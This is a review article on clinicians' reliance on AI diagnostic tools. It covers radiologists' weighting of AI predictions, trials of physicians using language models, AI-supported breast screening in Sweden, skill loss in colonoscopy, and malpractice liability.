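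The evidence for automation neglect is weaker than the estimates of 0.26 and 0.88 suggest. Radiologists' stated probabilities were too high, averaging 23% when the specialists found only 14.7% of cases positive. In one check, the researchers adjusted the unaided estimates to match how often the findings were actually present, and the weights became almost equal (b = 0.60 and d = 0.64). Radiologists may therefore have underweighted the AI mainly relative to their own stated certainty. The version of the model with signal dependence neglect still fitted best after this adjustment.

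The AI's percentages were also too high, averaging about 31% in the largest group, roughly twice the actual frequency. A radiologist who took a prediction of 30% literally would have treated a typical result as a warning, which could explain some of the harm from middling predictions. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether radiologists reason badly or misunderstand what the AI's predictions mean. They registered the experiment before collecting the data, but not this model.

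Another experiment casts doubt on the form of the equation. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 377 US residents judged whether people in photographs were over 21, before and after an AI recommendation. The same kind of model, fitted to their answers, gave weights of 0.51 on the AI and 0.78 on their own estimate, again showing automation neglect. But the model captured only 42% of the predictable variation in their answers, while two other rules captured over 90%. Participants changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted one they were nearly sure of, whereas the equation implies that near-certain estimates hardly change. The participants were not clinicians and saw a verdict instead of a probability, so radiologists may behave differently.

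### Which radiologists gained

Forty-eight percent of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI on the two main findings. If hospitals could identify these radiologists in advance, they could give the AI only to them.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for characteristics that predict which radiologists gain from AI. They studied 140 of the participants, using all 15 findings for which the AI made predictions. Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI did not predict who gained, and accuracy without the AI did not reliably predict it. They measured skill and improvement on separate sets of patients to avoid mistaking a lucky or unlucky reading for a real difference. When they used the same patients for both, less accurate radiologists falsely appeared to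 gain much more.

This seems to conflict with Dratsch's finding that experience protected radiologists from wrong suggestions, but the findings could both be true if inexperienced radiologists lose more from bad advice and also gain more from good advice. Dratsch measured the response to planted errors, while Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of an AI that was right more often than not.

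The size of the AI's error mattered much more than the radiologist's background. When the AI was within 20 percentage points of the specialists' average, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points. When the AI was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 16.8 points, though this group had only 371 readings, compared with about 176,000 in the first.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed all 227 radiologists and found that the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and average accuracy may predict how much they gain from AI. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose gap was one standard deviation smaller gained 0.49 percentage points more on average (p = 0.026). That is small in absolute terms but about as large as the average gain in his analysis, which was 0.52 points across the 15 findings. Among radiologists with similar gaps, the less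 accurate ones gained more.

The evidence for this is tentative, although it makes sense that people who know how often they are wrong would be better at deciding when to defer. The gap predicted nothing on its own, and the result was not statistically significant among 140 radiologists meant to match Yu's sample. Martin had not registered the analysis in advance. His measure also compares averages, so a radiologist could score perfectly without knowing which of their readings were wrong.

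### Dividing the cases between radiologists and AI

If radiologists combine the AI's predictions badly with their own, a hospital might do better to show them the predictions only in some cases. Agarwal and colleagues compared three ways of diagnosing airspace opacity: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. For each level of the AI's prediction, they chose the option with the lowest total cost, counting mistakes and about $10 for the radiologist's time. They inferred from the radiologists' treatment decisions that a false alarm typically costs half as much as a missed finding.

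Most cases went either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, an arrangement called role separation. When the AI's prediction was very low, seeing it helped radiologists, but the AI alone was still more accurate. When the prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing it. Using the two together was the best choice in few cases.

How cases should be divided between radiologists and the AI also depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly every case, because radiologists' time costs more than the mistakes they would prevent. As the cost rises, radiologists should take part in more cases, up to 51%, usually without the AI. Compared with sending every case to an unaided radiologist, the most accurate division reduces the cost of mistakes and saves $4.90 of radiologist time per case.

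If radiologists reasoned perfectly, they would share far more of the work with the AI. Even then, the AI alone would handle 21% of cases when a missed diagnosis costs $10,000, because the radiologist would only confirm its decision. The argument for separating the roles therefore depends largely on reasoning mistakes that training might reduce.

The researchers used the measured accuracy of each option, so these results don't depend on the estimates of b and d. However, the analysis treats one finding at a time, and the results depend on that. A radiologist usually has to check an X-ray for many problems, and letting the AI decide one of them saves little time if someone still has to look at the image. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they were receiving only the cases the AI was uncertain about.

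The best division will differ between AI systems and between findings. CheXpert dates from 2019, and a more accurate successor could probably decide more cases alone. CheXpert itself outperformed 89% of the radiologists at detecting atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), but only 43% at detecting pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung).

No patient's care depended on the radiologists' answers, which could have made them less careful. But their answers matched the specialists' about as often as the original doctors' readings of the same X-rays did, and offering some of the radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no measurable difference.

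The experiment's larger limitation is that it could not show how radiologists' use of an AI changes over months of ordinary work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists after a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have started to check it less.

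## What trials and clinical practice show about sharing the work

In their analysis, Agarwal and colleagues favoured letting either a radiologist or the AI decide most cases alone. In a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher who worked on that experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued more broadly for separating the roles of clinicians and AI. Other researchers want clinicians to keep reviewing the AI's output and are looking for ways to improve that review.

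### Separate roles or better review

Rajpurkar and Topol start from the problem that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves", as Rajpurkar put it in the Radiological Society of North America's report *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. If the radiologist and the AI do different jobs, the radiologist no longer has to weigh two opinions about the same image.

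The editorial proposes three forms of role separation. In an AI-first arrangement, the AI does the early work, such as summarising the patient's records, before the radiologist interprets the images. In a doctor-first arrangement, the radiologist interprets the images, then the AI drafts the report or suggests follow-up. Under case allocation, the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and they share the rest. For example, an AI might clear normal scans and pass abnormal ones to a radiologist.

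The two sequential arrangements mostly shift the problem of reliance to a different step. A radiologist who depends on an AI's summary can miss something the summary left out, and someone still has to check an AI's draft report. Case allocation removes the problem only for cases that either the radiologist or the AI handles alone.

Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes to test these ideas, so the editorial is a proposal and not evidence that role separation works. Rajpurkar also has a commercial interest, having co-founded a radiology AI company (Radiology Business, *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*). He has since suggested a more specific rule, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (2026). The AI would read the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would read the others, seeing the AI's output only when they were unsure. This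 would work only if clinicians knew when to be unsure, and Martin's analysis suggests that some are much better at this than others.

AI can already do some narrow jobs without a specialist. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes, in which an AI checked for eye damage on its own. It detected the damage in 87.2% of the people who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't. But the AI was checking for only one condition, while a radiologist reading a chest X-ray has to check for many.

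One argument for clinician review is that the AI often lacks information. It may receive only an image or a written summary, while a clinician can examine the patient, ask further questions and find out what the patient wants. Another argument is that when a licensed clinician makes the decision, patients know who is responsible for it. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that with an AI, responsibility is spread among the developer, the hospital and the user. *Human and Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* lists responsibility for patient care and ethical judgment among the tasks that remain central to the radiologist's role.

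Trials can test the argument about information, which justifies review only if what clinicians add improves decisions more than their mistakes in using the AI worsen them. The argument about responsibility could justify review even if review made decisions slightly less accurate.

### Physicians working with a language model

The best-known trial of physicians using a language model, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), took place in late 2023. Fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use ChatGPT (GPT-4) along with their usual reference sources, while the rest had only those sources. Graders who didn't know which group had written each answer scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

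The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference of 2 percentage points (95% interval −4 to 8) could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The physicians may not have received advice as good as the 92% suggests, so their under-use may be less severe than it looks. They wrote their own questions to ChatGPT, whereas the researchers tested GPT-4 alone with a prompt they had refined. The scoring may also have favoured a model that can quickly write out the evidence for every diagnosis. And the 92% came from only three runs through the six cases, so GPT-4's lead over physicians working without it is uncertain (95% interval 2 to 30 points).

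Several of the same researchers then built a system that depended less on the physician's skill at writing prompts. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 standing instructions to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's, list their disagreements and criticise each diagnosis. Seventy physicians worked on the six cases Goh and colleagues had used. Some saw the AI's analysis before answering, while the others answered first and could revise their answers after seeing it.

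Ihsan Qazi, who led the trial in Pakistan that planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, also led *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with no planted errors. Fifty-eight physicians in Pakistan completed it, again after 20 hours of training in AI. The researchers gave some of them access to GPT-4o and limited the others to conventional resources.

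| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, physician answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Trained physicians in Pakistan | 43% | 71% | about 83% |

(The scores from Goh and colleagues are medians and the others are means.)

Assisted physicians came closer to the AI's score in the later trials, but they did not fully close the gap in any trial. In the 2024 trial, assistance closed only about a tenth of the gap between physicians' unassisted score and the AI's. In the later trials, it closed more than half. Everett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between assisted physicians and the AI alone, but they graded only 30 of the AI's answers, too few to rule out a modest difference.

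Why the gap narrowed is less clear. Everett and colleagues credit their workflow, since GPT-4 alone did no better than it had in the earlier trial. But they had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, and their physicians had more experience with such tools: 39% used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% of Goh's participants. The 75% baseline also came from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI's analysis, so some of their improvement may come from having a second look. The trial in Pakistan can't show what training contributed, because both groups received it.

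Everett's results also complicate the advice that clinicians should commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Seeing it first may have made them defer to the AI more, as it did in Xu's experiment. Deferring more would have raised their average score because the AI was more accurate than they were, but it would lower scores if the AI were less accurate than the physicians.

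The AI was also less independent when the physicians answered first, even though it had instructions to ignore their answers. Physicians in that group pasted their answers into the system. In 48% of the cases the researchers sampled, all three of the physician's diagnoses reappeared in the AI's own list, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. A better design would have the physician and the AI each record an answer before seeing the other's.

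Physicians caught some of the AI's mistakes. One noticed that the system had reported a fever in a patient whose temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold. In the Pakistani trial, physicians outscored the AI in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, Qazi's university. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and context that the AI seemed to have missed. Uneven grading and luck probably explain some of the 31%. Still, a physician who could recognise such cases and follow the AI in the rest would do better than the AI alone.

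Written cases are a poor test of the argument that clinicians have information the AI lacks, because both get the same facts, which a clinician has already gathered and summarised. A more recent study by Brodeur and colleagues (2026) compared a later model with attending physicians on 76 emergency department cases. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis at initial triage in 67.1% of cases, and the physicians did so in 50.0% to 55.3%. This study also used only text, so it doesn't show how much a physician gains from seeing the patient.

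### AI in Swedish breast screening

The MASAI trial tested AI in a working breast screening programme in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard procedure or to screening supported by an AI called Transpara.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes screening in which AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, about a tenth of the total, and one radiologist read each of the others. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists looked at the image without the marks before turning them on, but they could see the risk score from the start. They were instructed to recall women in the highest-risk 1% for more tests, unless the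 finding was obviously a false alarm.

MASAI therefore combined the two approaches. The AI decided how much attention each mammogram received, but a radiologist still read every one.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the cancers found and the workload. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a woman's screening found nothing, either before her next screening or within two years of her last one.

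| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI-supported procedure found 76 more cancers with only 83 more recalls, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but a large increase is unlikely because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

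The interval cancer result is the most relevant to over-reliance. If low scores had led radiologists to overlook many visible tumours, some should have appeared later as interval cancers. MASAI doesn't contradict the losses that Taib and colleagues measured, but it suggests that such losses were too few in this programme to outweigh the benefits.

The rise in sensitivity calls for caution because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists would probably have found many of the extra cancers at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. These findings are encouraging, but the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

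MASAI doesn't show how much the radiologists trusted the AI, because it compared two complete procedures. A radiologist who recalled a woman might have spotted the tumour unaided, looked harder because of a high score, noticed a mark made by the AI, or followed the instruction about the highest-risk cases. To measure trust, researchers would have to record each decision before and after the radiologist saw the AI's output, or hide the score from some radiologists at random. The results also come from one AI product and 16 mostly experienced radiologists at a single reading unit.

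*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. The AI could send a mammogram to a meeting where radiologists decided jointly, even if neither reader had found anything suspicious. This combination did better than two radiologists alone. The design keeps the AI from influencing the initial readings, but radiologists at the meeting still have to decide how seriously to take the AI's warning.

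### Whether clinicians lose skill

Both approaches depend on clinicians keeping their skills, either to catch the AI's mistakes when they review its work or to handle cases alone under role separation.

A 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues suggests that routine use of AI could erode those skills. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI can mark possible ones on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies performed without AI fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% before doctors began using AI routinely to 22.4% afterwards.

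The study compared two periods, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have kept their skill but become used to waiting for marks, and so searched less actively when none appeared. They might drop that habit after a few weeks without AI. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test them all without it.

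Colonoscopy trials have also found large benefits while the AI is running. In a trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Wang and colleagues found a rise from 20.3% to 29.1% among 1,058 patients. A hospital that always used AI could therefore find more adenomas even if its doctors became worse at finding them without it. That loss of skill would matter most when the AI was unavailable or had started to perform badly without anyone noticing. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed bowel cancer.

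### How the risk of a lawsuit affects reliance

Clinicians may also follow an AI because rejecting its advice could count against them in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), a November report for the news site Axios, describes experiments with mock jurors. Its main figures come from a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in the journal *NEJM AI*.

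More than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong. When the AI had found what the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the plaintiff in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Fewer did so when the AI had missed it too. Telling participants the AI's error rate also made them more lenient towards the radiologist.

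In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that missing an abnormality the AI correctly found could be legally worse for a radiologist than missing it without using AI.

These attitudes give radiologists a reason to agree with the AI whether or not it is right. A radiologist who dismisses a correct warning risks a lawsuit, while one who accepts a false warning may only order an unnecessary test. Bernstein is concerned about this kind of defensive medicine. Fear of lawsuits could therefore reduce under-use but increase over-reliance. It also weakens the case for clinician review, which works only if clinicians are willing to overrule the AI.

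The study measured what mock jurors thought of short written cases, not what radiologists do. Real jurors hear from lawyers and expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other. Few legal precedents exist to show how they would treat a dispute over AI.

The way radiologists use AI may affect how jurors judge them. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a hypothetical malpractice case. Nearly 75% thought a radiologist who reviewed the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for one who reviewed it twice and reached the same wrong conclusion. Hospitals therefore have a legal reason to ask for a second review, although it would use up some of the time AI saves.

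Role separation would raise a different legal question, because if an AI cleared a scan alone, no radiologist would have made the decision. The American Medical Association wants AI companies to take on more of the risk. In November 2026 it called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, and it is also pressing to require the companies to carry adequate liability insurance.
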